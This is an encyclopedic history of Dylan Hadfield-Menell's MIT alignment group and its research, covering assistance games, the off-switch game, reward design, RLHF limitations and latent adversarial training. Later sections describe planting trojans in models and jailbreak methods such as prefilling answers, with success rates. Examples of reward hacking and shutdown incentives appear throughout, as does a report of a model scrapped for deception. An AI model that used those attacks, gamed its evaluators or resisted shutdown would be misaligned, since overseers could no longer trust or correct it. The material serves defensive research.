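# The MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group: founding and history under Dylan Hadfield-Menell

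## Hadfield-Menell's work on reward design at Berkeley, up to 2021

The Algorithmic Alignment Group is the research group of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It belongs to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and studies AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, its subjects include groups of AI systems, pairs of a person and a machine, and society's oversight of machine learning.

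The group's initial ideas date from Hadfield-Menell's years as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where his advisers were Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. He already had bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science and electrical engineering from MIT, according to the MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, and he returned there as an assistant professor in July 2021. Earlier in his PhD, he worked on motion planning for robots. In a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, he recalled that it was his job to make sure the tests and simulations captured what he wanted from the robot. Nobody needed a theory of how to do that job, because mistakes in the laboratory were tolerable and a failed experiment might at worst break some hardware, but outside the laboratory the details often have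 to be right the first time.

The engineer gives a learning system a reward function, a numerical score for it to maximise. This is almost always a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that leaves out some of what people want. In a later interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot vacuum that scores points for sucking up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the clean floor and suck it up again. By his usual standard of safety, people should end up no worse off than if they had never switched the robot on, however badly the designer states its goal.

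### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share the person's goal, but only the person knows it at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out what Hadfield-Menell regards as the simplest case. It adds a second player to a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of planning, in which an agent takes actions that change the state of the world and collects rewards along the way. A parameter θ, drawn at random before play begins, determines the reward function. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. On each turn, both observe the state, act, and receive the same reward, the human's. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither behavior is written into the objective.

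The assistance game differs from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. In the assistance game, a robot that had watched someone's morning routine would have the coffee ready for them. A robot that naively maximised the inferred reward function would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee itself. That flaw is easy to fix, but inverse reinforcement learning also treats people as if they did not know the robot was watching, which is a harder problem. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The person would do better to explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are and let the robot try.

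In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above one-half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that the best pair of strategies need not include expert demonstration. In a navigation task, they also found that a robot shown the expert's route learned where the highest reward was and little else, while a demonstration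 that visited several high-reward areas gave it a better estimate of rewards across the whole map.

Games with hidden information usually take a great deal of computation to solve. Because only θ is hidden here, the game can be reduced to a planning problem for a single agent, though one with an enormous set of possible actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

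In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the model to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. If the human stops only harmful actions, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once then yields 2 on average, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 6. The result requires that the robot be uncertain what the human wants and that the human choose reasonably well. A robot certain of the objective has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an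 off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the limitation that a robot has less incentive to accept shutdown when it is certain of the goal and knows the human is irrational.

Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli, a fellow researcher at Berkeley, then extended this to a game with many rounds. As he described it to Filan, a robot that weighs each order against its own estimate of the human's goal does better than one that simply obeys, if its model includes the features the human cares about. Extra features do little harm because the robot eventually learns to ignore them. But if enough relevant features are missing, the robot may disobey in the first round, and it generally never recovers. The reassuring result about off switches therefore depends on someone having chosen the right features beforehand.

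### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating the task, and they test it in the situations they have thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about the true one. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works well on dirt and grass, the only terrain she expects. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never mentioned. If it takes her function literally, it drives straight through.

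The proposed inference goes as follows.

1. Alice has a true reward in mind, with weights w* on the features of the terrain, and a particular training environment M. She writes down a proxy with weights w̃.
2. The robot assumes that she chose w̃ because it leads to good behaviour in M. The probability of her choosing it is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true reward that a robot following w̃ would expect to earn in M, and β measures how good a designer the robot takes her to be.
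3. Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability of each candidate for w*, given w̃ and M, is proportional to the probability from step 2 multiplied by the candidate's prior probability.
4. The robot plans with the whole range of plausible rewards, and does so cautiously, avoiding routes that some of them rate as very bad.

There was no lava in M, so a reward function that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour there. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence between them. The robot is as uncertain about lava as it was before she wrote anything, and at step 4 it goes around. Her reward function has to be interpreted in light of the alternatives she had and the environment she chose it for. The authors compare this to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said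 so.

Step 3 is hard to compute exactly, because it requires knowing how well every possible proxy would have done in M. One shortcut is to try a finite sample of proxies. Another is to solve M with Alice's proxy, treat the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors tested the method in a grid world they named Lavaland. In two versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In two harder versions, the designer had built no lava indicator, and the robot had to reason from raw observations. With cautious planning it avoided the lava even then, and the approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally. Cautious planning also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed, with one registering a cell as grass and the other registering it as the target.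 A robot that took the reward literally headed for such cells, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The robot needs information about which environment the designer had in mind. This is easy to provide in a grid world but much harder for a product with years of undocumented tuning. The inference also can't distinguish lava from a harmless surface that was absent from training, so the robot would detour around both.

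### When the proxy leaves something out

*Inverse Reward Design* concerns what a machine should do with a flawed objective. To study the separate question of how much damage the flaw can cause, the Berkeley work drew on economics. In a principal–agent problem, a principal sets incentives for an agent whose interests differ; the standard example is an employer and an employee. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared a reward function to an employment contract. Contracts usually leave things out, perhaps necessarily, and people cope by relying on structures outside the text. They proposed research on machines that could do the same. Hadfield-Menell also took the title of his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from this comparison.

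In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the comparison into theorems. In their model, the human cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the robot's proxy objective refers to fewer than L attributes. They assume only that the robot raises the proxy as high as possible.

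Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final. Some minimums are tolerable, so this need not be a disaster. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is. The main one is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If that holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes the human's utility below any given level, however clever the algorithm. The main condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses and some technical requirements are met.

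Suppose utility is √a + √b, a and b together can use at most 10 units of a budget, and the proxy counts only a. The world starts at a = 1, b = 5, where utility is 3.24 and 4 units of the budget are unused. The robot first spends those units on a, which raises utility to 4.47 at a = 5, b = 5. After that, it can increase a only by reducing b. At a = 10, b = 0, the proxy reaches its maximum and utility is 3.16, slightly below its starting value. The loss is small because b cannot drop below zero; the unlimited losses in the theorem require an omitted attribute that can fall much further.

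The paper gives the example of a recommender system whose owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy contains revenue and engagement because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same happened when any other pair of attributes was used as the proxy.

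One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. Improving a suitable proxy then improves true utility, but the designer has to protect many things without knowing what they are. The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and sends the robot a new proxy or an order to switch off. Updating alone does not guarantee an improvement, because a robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot does not waste resources, and prove that small improvements in the proxy then improve true utility if the proxy contains the attributes the human currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require.

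In the illustration, an extra unit of a is worth about 0.50 at the start and an extra unit of b about 0.22, so a robot that counts only a moves in the right direction at first. At a = 5, b = 5, an extra unit of either is worth the same. A human who stops the robot there gets a total value of 4.47, the highest the budget allows. In a May 2021 Imbue interview, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell said that proxies used this way may not define what people want in the long run but can "provide local directions of improvement".

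The theorem on omitted attributes is more convincing than the remedy. It requires scarcity, a robot that keeps optimizing, trade-offs that eventually stop being worthwhile, and an omitted attribute that can fall far enough, but under those conditions it holds whichever attributes the designer puts in the proxy. Updating the proxy works only if the human knows at each check which attributes matter most, including ones like community well-being that were left out because they are hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to the time between checks, and it must not obstruct the next update, which raises the off-switch problem again.

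### The limits he stated in 2021

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool for stating assumptions about a person and a machine precisely and studying what follows. He thought that designing the AI technology of the time as the solution to an assistance game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Such a system would have to track its uncertainty about human goals, and he thought the available inference methods could not do this for a system capable enough to pose that risk. He did expect benefits for ordinary products. A company such as Facebook might aim its recommendations at something richer than clicks, and designers would plan for continuing oversight from the start.

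He also openly discussed the models' assumptions. A system can only learn about goals that its designers allowed for, and a website that measures engagement may not measure how much people regret it. The basic game assumes that the human knows θ from the start, but a child who has never tasted tea or coffee doesn't yet know which they prefer. A later paper with Lawrence Chan let the person learn their preferences by trying things. Other difficulties looked harder to remove. A robot cannot always tell from behaviour alone whether a person has made a mistake or is pursuing something the robot does not measure. People also have limited time and patience for working out what they want, so even the best solution to the game may leave part of the goal unknown.

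A person who agrees on a code with the robot can convey far more than a demonstration would, but if the robot decodes the message differently, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. When demonstrations fail, the failures are less severe. This tradeoff matters for goals stated in language, which the group began working on after 2021.

Russell has since made a related argument about the whole field. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, he regrets having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think that the only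 solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also objects that it leads them to imagine engineers aligning a system once and then leaving it to run. He rejects the usual alternative of fixing an objective in advance because it repeats the mistake of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family to the wish. The assistance game was an attempt to avoid both approaches by having the machine act on a goal it never fully knows. For the models that companies are releasing now, Russell wants compulsory state certification before release, as for passenger aircraft.

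## Setting up the group at MIT, and its place there

Hadfield-Menell joined MIT's Faculty of Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in July 2021, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. He received the Bonnie and Marty (1964) Tenenbaum career development chair, an endowed post for junior professors. His department, EECS, announced the appointment in *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships* and backdated it to 1 July.

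Neither Hadfield-Menell nor MIT seems to have announced the founding of a group. MIT AeroAstro's *School of Engineering welcomes new faculty*, which introduced him and 14 other new professors in 2021, describes his research but does not mention a group. The earliest trace of the name is in the CV of Rui-Jie Yew, a student who began a master's degree under him that year. She lists the Algorithmic Alignment Group as her base for the whole degree, although she updated the CV as late as 2024. The group's list of publications starts in 2022. The founding date of July 2021 is therefore inferred from his appointment. He could not have run a group at MIT much earlier, and the group was publishing within about a year.

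### Department, laboratory and group

MIT professors usually belong to several academic units. Hadfield-Menell's department is Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), which contains the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making and reports to both the School of Engineering and the Schwarzman College of Computing. He does his research in CSAIL, a laboratory whose members come from several departments. Its theorists include professors of mathematics as well as of EECS, according to MIT CSAIL's *Faculty*.

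CSAIL groups its investigators into research communities. Hadfield-Menell belongs to the Embodied Intelligence Group, which has about twenty investigators. CSAIL says the community's goal is "to understand the nature of intelligent behavior in the physical world", both by studying human intelligence and by building robots. Hadfield-Menell came from robot motion planning and still listed it among his interests when MIT hired him, which helps explain why people who work on recommender systems and law are based there. The community also includes researchers on language and learning.

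The Algorithmic Alignment Group consists of Hadfield-Menell and the students and postdocs he supervises. A research centre is larger, with several professors who each have their own lab. One example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which his adviser Stuart Russell founded. Its *Our People* page includes Emma Pierson, who develops machine-learning methods for studying inequality and healthcare and recruits her own doctoral students. A centre can outlast any one of its professors, but a group like Hadfield-Menell's depends on its head, and its subjects shift as students come and go.

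Students also do much of the day-to-day teaching in such a group. Stephen Casper, one of Hadfield-Menell's first doctoral students, told Effective Thesis, which advises students on research topics, that advisers are usually busy and that most conversations in a lab are with "the people you sit next to". He advised applicants to weigh their future labmates about as heavily as the professor.

### The early mission

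The 2021 announcements stated the mission in its narrowest form, as algorithms that pursue their users' intended goals. In an interview with Imbue two months before he started, Hadfield-Menell had described it in terms of what he called normative information. Whether a program has predicted an image's pixels correctly has a definite answer, but whether a system behaves well depends on who built it and what they wanted. He said most of his research was about the channels through which people convey normative information to a machine, and about making sure that its behaviour then matches their goal closely enough.

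Reward functions and demonstrations are channels of this kind, and he had studied both at Berkeley. In the interview he added datasets. He expected machine learning to take on the role that compilers have now, which is to translate code that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. In his comparison, the source code is a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The labels rank possible behaviours, and training translates the ranking into the parameters of a neural network. If he is right, whoever labels the data is writing an objective, and can leave things out of it just as someone writing a reward function can.

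Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that made Hadfield-Menell a fellow in 2022, describes the group's work more broadly, ranging from groups of AI systems to society's oversight of machine learning. The assistance game covers only part of that range. Imbue had already introduced him in May 2021 as someone working on the goals of users, designers and "society in general", so the apparent shift from users in 2021 to society in 2022 probably has more to do with who was writing than with any change of plan.

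The Algorithmic Alignment Group's home page lists five contexts in which the group studies how people and AI systems interact: value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, words or feedback, was the subject at Berkeley, but little of the group's first year of output is about it. The group's *Research* page lists seven papers for 2022. Casper co-wrote four of them, all on attacking or interpreting neural networks, which belongs under debugging. The other three are about contracts between AI agents, the disclosure of harms by companies, and, closest to value learning, the way people's preferences change when they use recommender systems.

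### The first members

The spread of subjects makes more sense once one knows who the students were.

Casper had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and in a Harvard laboratory before he came to MIT. In his second year he told Effective Thesis that all his current projects involved attacking networks and "interpreting them by attacking them". An image altered just enough to fool a network can reveal which features the network was relying on. He also divided AI safety research into four clusters: deep learning, conceptual work, applications, and governance and society. He put himself in the first. He felt least qualified to discuss governance, though he thought it might be among the most neglected and most important clusters. He is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School.

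Andreas Haupt began his doctorate at MIT in 2019, two years before Hadfield-Menell arrived. Hadfield-Menell became one of his four supervisors, along with Alessandro Bonatti, Eric Maskin and David Parkes. Haupt's degree was in engineering-economic systems, and his thesis was on the economics of personalisation. As he describes it in Stanford HAI's *Andreas Alexander Haupt*, he studied economic institutions that try to learn what their participants want, and how large-scale estimation affects their design. He brought to the group a training in market design that a computer science degree would not usually provide.

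Phillip Christoffersen came from the University of Toronto. He works at the intersection of alignment and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The subjects he lists on his own page include settings with several learning agents and turning conceptual questions about alignment into formal ones.

Rachel Ma joined in September 2023 from Brown University, where she studied computer science and music. She is interested in assistants that help people with everyday tasks in open-ended situations and adapt to one person's preferences without losing their general abilities. Of the five doctoral students here, she works on the subject closest to the assistance game.

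Stewart Slocum is named in the group's publications from 2023. He works on language models, including how they learn from human preferences. The bibliography *Stewart Slocum* also lists a 2025 paper on how deeply these models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them.

Yew, who wrote the 2022 paper on disclosure with Hadfield-Menell, took a master's degree in technology and policy at MIT from 2021 to 2023 with him as her adviser, then left for a doctorate in computer science at Brown. She told the MIT Technology and Policy Program in an interview that she wanted to know how law and policy influence the technical problems that private organisations take on. She had presented the disclosure paper, on giving companies a reason to look for harms their AI systems might cause and make them public, and research on how an Illinois biometric privacy law applies to software that processes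 faces. Prajna Soni also took a master's degree in technology policy under Hadfield-Menell, along with one in computer science, and worked in the group from March 2023 to May 2024. The group therefore had people working on law and policy from its first year, when Casper was still researching attacks on neural networks.

### Funding

Public records account for only part of the group's money. The earliest dated item is Hadfield-Menell's 2022 early career fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme. His project takes up a problem from Berkeley, that a robot can't learn a goal its designer did not allow for. Statisticians call the set of goals the robot considers possible the support of its probability distribution. Under Bayes' rule, a goal outside that set keeps a probability of zero whatever the person says or does, because the rule only multiplies the starting probability.

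Hadfield-Menell proposed to build systems that adapt the range of values they consider as their ability to influence the world changes. A robot that can only vacuum a floor needs few hypotheses about what its owner cares about. If it can also order supplies and let visitors in, it needs more, because it can do many more things the owner might mind. Schmidt Sciences was also interested in the ethics of this. A machine that revises the range of things it might value is in some ways like a child whose ideas of good and evil change as it grows up, and it is not obvious what should happen when an AI system's judgement develops like that.

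Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has supported Hadfield-Menell at least twice. He was one of the recipients of a $15,700,072 programme for alignment projects that use deep learning. Open Philanthropy's list of recipients, which may be incomplete, names 23 researchers and puts him with seven others under "Truthful and honest AI". Open Philanthropy has not published how much each researcher received.

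The other grant was too small to pay for a full-time researcher. In September 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, payable to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that gives university research groups free services and support, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

Some students had their own funding. Casper held a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). Ma had an MIT Presidential Fellowship. Open Philanthropy classed both of its grants under potential risks from advanced AI, so a good part of the recorded outside funding came from funders worried about catastrophe. The group's stated aim of making AI "more safe and socially beneficial" is much broader than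 preventing catastrophe.

### Other AI safety work at MIT

The group with the most similar name is MIT AI Alignment, a student organisation. Its main course is an eight-week introduction to AI safety that takes two hours a week and requires no background in AI. Members get a 24-hour office, free computing and access to research discussions. People from outside MIT can join. It reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni.

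Open Philanthropy recommended much larger grants for the student group than the one it made to Hadfield-Menell's group by name. In December 2023 it recommended $612,470 for the students' operating costs and office space, about twenty times as much, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. In October 2024 it recommended another $1,170,000, which the students shared with a similar organisation at Harvard. Both grants went through a local non-profit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The difference in size is little evidence of which work the funder valued more, since MIT already provides a professor with a salary and an office.

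FutureTech, under Neil Thompson, studies the economics and technical trends of computing. It has a director and heads for operations, AI and algorithms, as well as many affiliated professors, so it looks more like a centre than like Hadfield-Menell's group. Longterm Wiki reproduces an Open Philanthropy text recommending $550,688 for Thompson's research on how better algorithms affect economic growth, and for collecting data on how much computing power machine-learning methods use and how well they perform. This kind of work helps people forecast AI progress but is not aimed at changing how a model behaves.

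The most ambitious aim of the physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT is to extract what a neural network has learned and rebuild it in a form that allows a mathematical proof of how it will behave. Casper's interpretability research also starts with a network whose workings nobody understands, but he looks for flaws and does not aim at proof. Tegmark co-wrote a 2024 paper on audits of AI systems with Casper and Hadfield-Menell. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for Casper's fellowship.

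Jacob Andreas, who works on language models, belongs to the same Embodied Intelligence community. In a 2025 talk, which appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Friend, Flatterer, or Foe*, he discussed what it means for a language model to "know" something and how it should communicate uncertainty. By then he had written a paper with Casper and Hadfield-Menell on why a model's answers can disagree with its internal representation of the truth.

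Andreea Bobu shares more of Hadfield-Menell's background than anyone else in this list, having also earned her doctorate at Berkeley with Anca Dragan. She is now an assistant professor in aeronautics and in CSAIL. Bobu studies how a person and a robot can efficiently arrive at a shared representation of a task, and tests her methods with robot arms and human participants. She has written two papers with Ma and Hadfield-Menell about inferring goals from conversation. Lindsay Sanneman, another link to robotics, was a postdoc who split her time between Hadfield-Menell's group and Julie Shah's Interactive Robotics Group. She worked on making AI systems explain themselves to people.

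MIT also has a college-wide initiative called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing, which gives seed grants to researchers and runs a programme for student scholars. On 30 April 2026 it held a symposium where Hadfield-Menell moderated a panel on alignment, with speakers from MIT, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MIT News' *The crucial human component in computing and AI* reports two of his questions. The first was how to account for distortion when values pass from a user to a machine, which is the problem he had worked on since Berkeley. The second was who decides which values go in, which the assistance game does not address because it starts with a particular person whose goal the robot is to serve.

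Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, compared a good AI system to a judge, who should have good character but still interpret the rules, and who need not be the best person who ever lived. He thought AI should follow people's instructions and use its character to interpret them. Bailey Flanigan, a political scientist at MIT, thought the most important problem was deciding who is entitled to govern different kinds of AI system. Her colleague Bernardo Zacka was more concerned about the institutions that AI is replacing, and thought it urgent to understand why they work as they do and what wisdom they contain.

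## Technical research from incentives to language models, 2022–2025

The group's technical work at MIT began with settings where several machines each pursue their own reward, unlike an assistance game, where the person and the machine share a goal.

### Contracts between selfish agents

Selfish learning agents in a shared environment can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed in *Get It in Writing* that such agents be allowed to sign contracts that move reward between them. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract specifies transfers of reward for each state of the world and each combination of actions, and the transfers always add up to zero. It can also include a transfer on signing. The agents can still take any action, but the contract reduces their reward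 for some actions.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Under a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 3, the defector instead gets 2 and the cooperator gets 3, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| Player's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
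|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other does, as would any payment above 2. Both players then get 3 instead of 1, so both have a reason to sign.

Two simpler remedies fail. If agents can only give each other reward as they play, the stable outcomes of the game stay the same. Letting agents commit to particular actions does not help in Cleanup, a test game in which apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so no selfish agent would commit to it unless other agents rewarded it.

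Christoffersen and his coauthors proved that if every agent can observe the whole state and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that does not rest on empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The proposer must leave the others at least as well off as they would be without a contract but can keep the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. The resulting split can be unfair. In the example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 2 and finish with 5, while the other player still gets 1. Designers can limit the transfers, but this may lower the total. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

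The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, cars approaching a merge had to let an ambulance through. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning and contracts did well in the simple games, far better than selfish agents without contracts. They did worse in the larger versions of Cleanup, possibly because proposers settled on bad contracts before any agents had learned to respond to good ones. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three complex games, this procedure almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the agents' total reward. The exception was the two-agent version of Harvest, a game about overpicking apples, where the field was so large that the agents hardly got in each other's way and separate training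 worked best. The single controller also beat the new procedure in a simple investment game.

The researchers wrote the possible contracts for each game by hand. In Harvest, the contract penalized an agent for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby, a rule that someone could write only after working out what was going wrong. Instead of choosing what to reward, the designer now had to choose what a contract could cover. Enforcement was also perfect, because the contract changed the agents' rewards directly.

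*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) modelled how recommendations change people's tastes, and gave an example in which measures of engagement and diversity fail to identify a good recommender system. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on interpretability, concentrating on methods that explain a neural network through its internal components.

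### Human feedback as a proxy

By 2023, companies were fine-tuning their leading language models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model trained on a large body of text and collects human judgments of its outputs, usually by asking which of two answers is better. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these judgments and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

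*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogues problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy, meaning the behaviour that the final model learns. Its 32 authors included Hadfield-Menell, his former adviser Anca Dragan and several of his students. They called a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

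Some problems with feedback come from limits on what evaluators can see. In one earlier experiment, people judged a robot hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move in front of the object instead of grasping it. Casper and his coauthors classed this problem as tractable, but they classed the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, since people make mistakes even with full information and plenty of time. In another study, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

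The form of the feedback can also lead a model to produce worse answers. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates them 0. B's average rating is 4, but the evaluator prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so a model trained on the comparisons learns to produce A.

A single reward model has to represent many people, although the studies that Casper and his coauthors cite found that annotators agreed with one another and with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. Even with correct labels, a reward model can learn to reward features that only happened to accompany good answers. A later review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), likewise found that RLHF often learns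 correlations instead of the causes of people's judgments.

The policy can have problems even when the rewards are right. A model may learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training, a problem the authors considered fundamental. They considered vulnerability to attack tractable, along with mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety.

Reward models relate directly to the Berkeley work because each is a proxy objective that a network learns from data. A reward model measures people's approval, which can differ from what benefits them, and the paper cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem as a reason to expect trouble when a system optimises this proxy hard. The penalty for diverging from the original model limits the damage. Without it, language models often learned to produce nonsense that scored well. Collecting new feedback as the model changes resembles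 the Berkeley remedy of updating the proxy, and also depends on people noticing what has gone wrong.

The line between tractable and fundamental problems depends on how one defines RLHF, and the paper calls it soft. The distinction is little help in judging which problems are most dangerous. The paper recommends using several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Over the next two years, members of the group worked on vulnerability to attack and mode collapse, two of the problems classed as tractable.

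### Training against disturbances inside the network

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. This often fails against kinds of attack the developers did not anticipate. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only with a certain trigger, such as a keyword. Trojans are especially hard to defend against because developers who don't know the trigger cannot train against it.

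Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, disturbed the model's internal activations instead, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Such a disturbance might set off a hidden behaviour without anyone finding the input that triggers it. Call the earlier layers f and the later layers g. For each input xᵢ with correct output yᵢ, L measures the model's error. Training then solves

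min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ], where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner step finds the most damaging disturbance δᵢ no larger than ε. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error under that disturbance. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δᵢ to the input. Other researchers had already used the latent version against familiar attacks, and this paper tested it against failures the developer had not foreseen.

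The researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier, trained it further on clean images, and tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack absent from its training. They scored each method by the area under a curve plotting accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. The latent method improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. For trojans triggered by natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks.

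The results for language were weaker. The latent method's advantage in a text classifier was about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight language model, it removed the same trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one training dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, either method strengthened a trojan instead of removing it.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) then used disturbances that push the model towards a specific harmful answer, and trained the model to give the harmless one anyway. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% with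 adversarial training added. In another attack, a second language model keeps rewording the request. Refusal training alone raised this attack's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding adversarial training lowered it to 3.3%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

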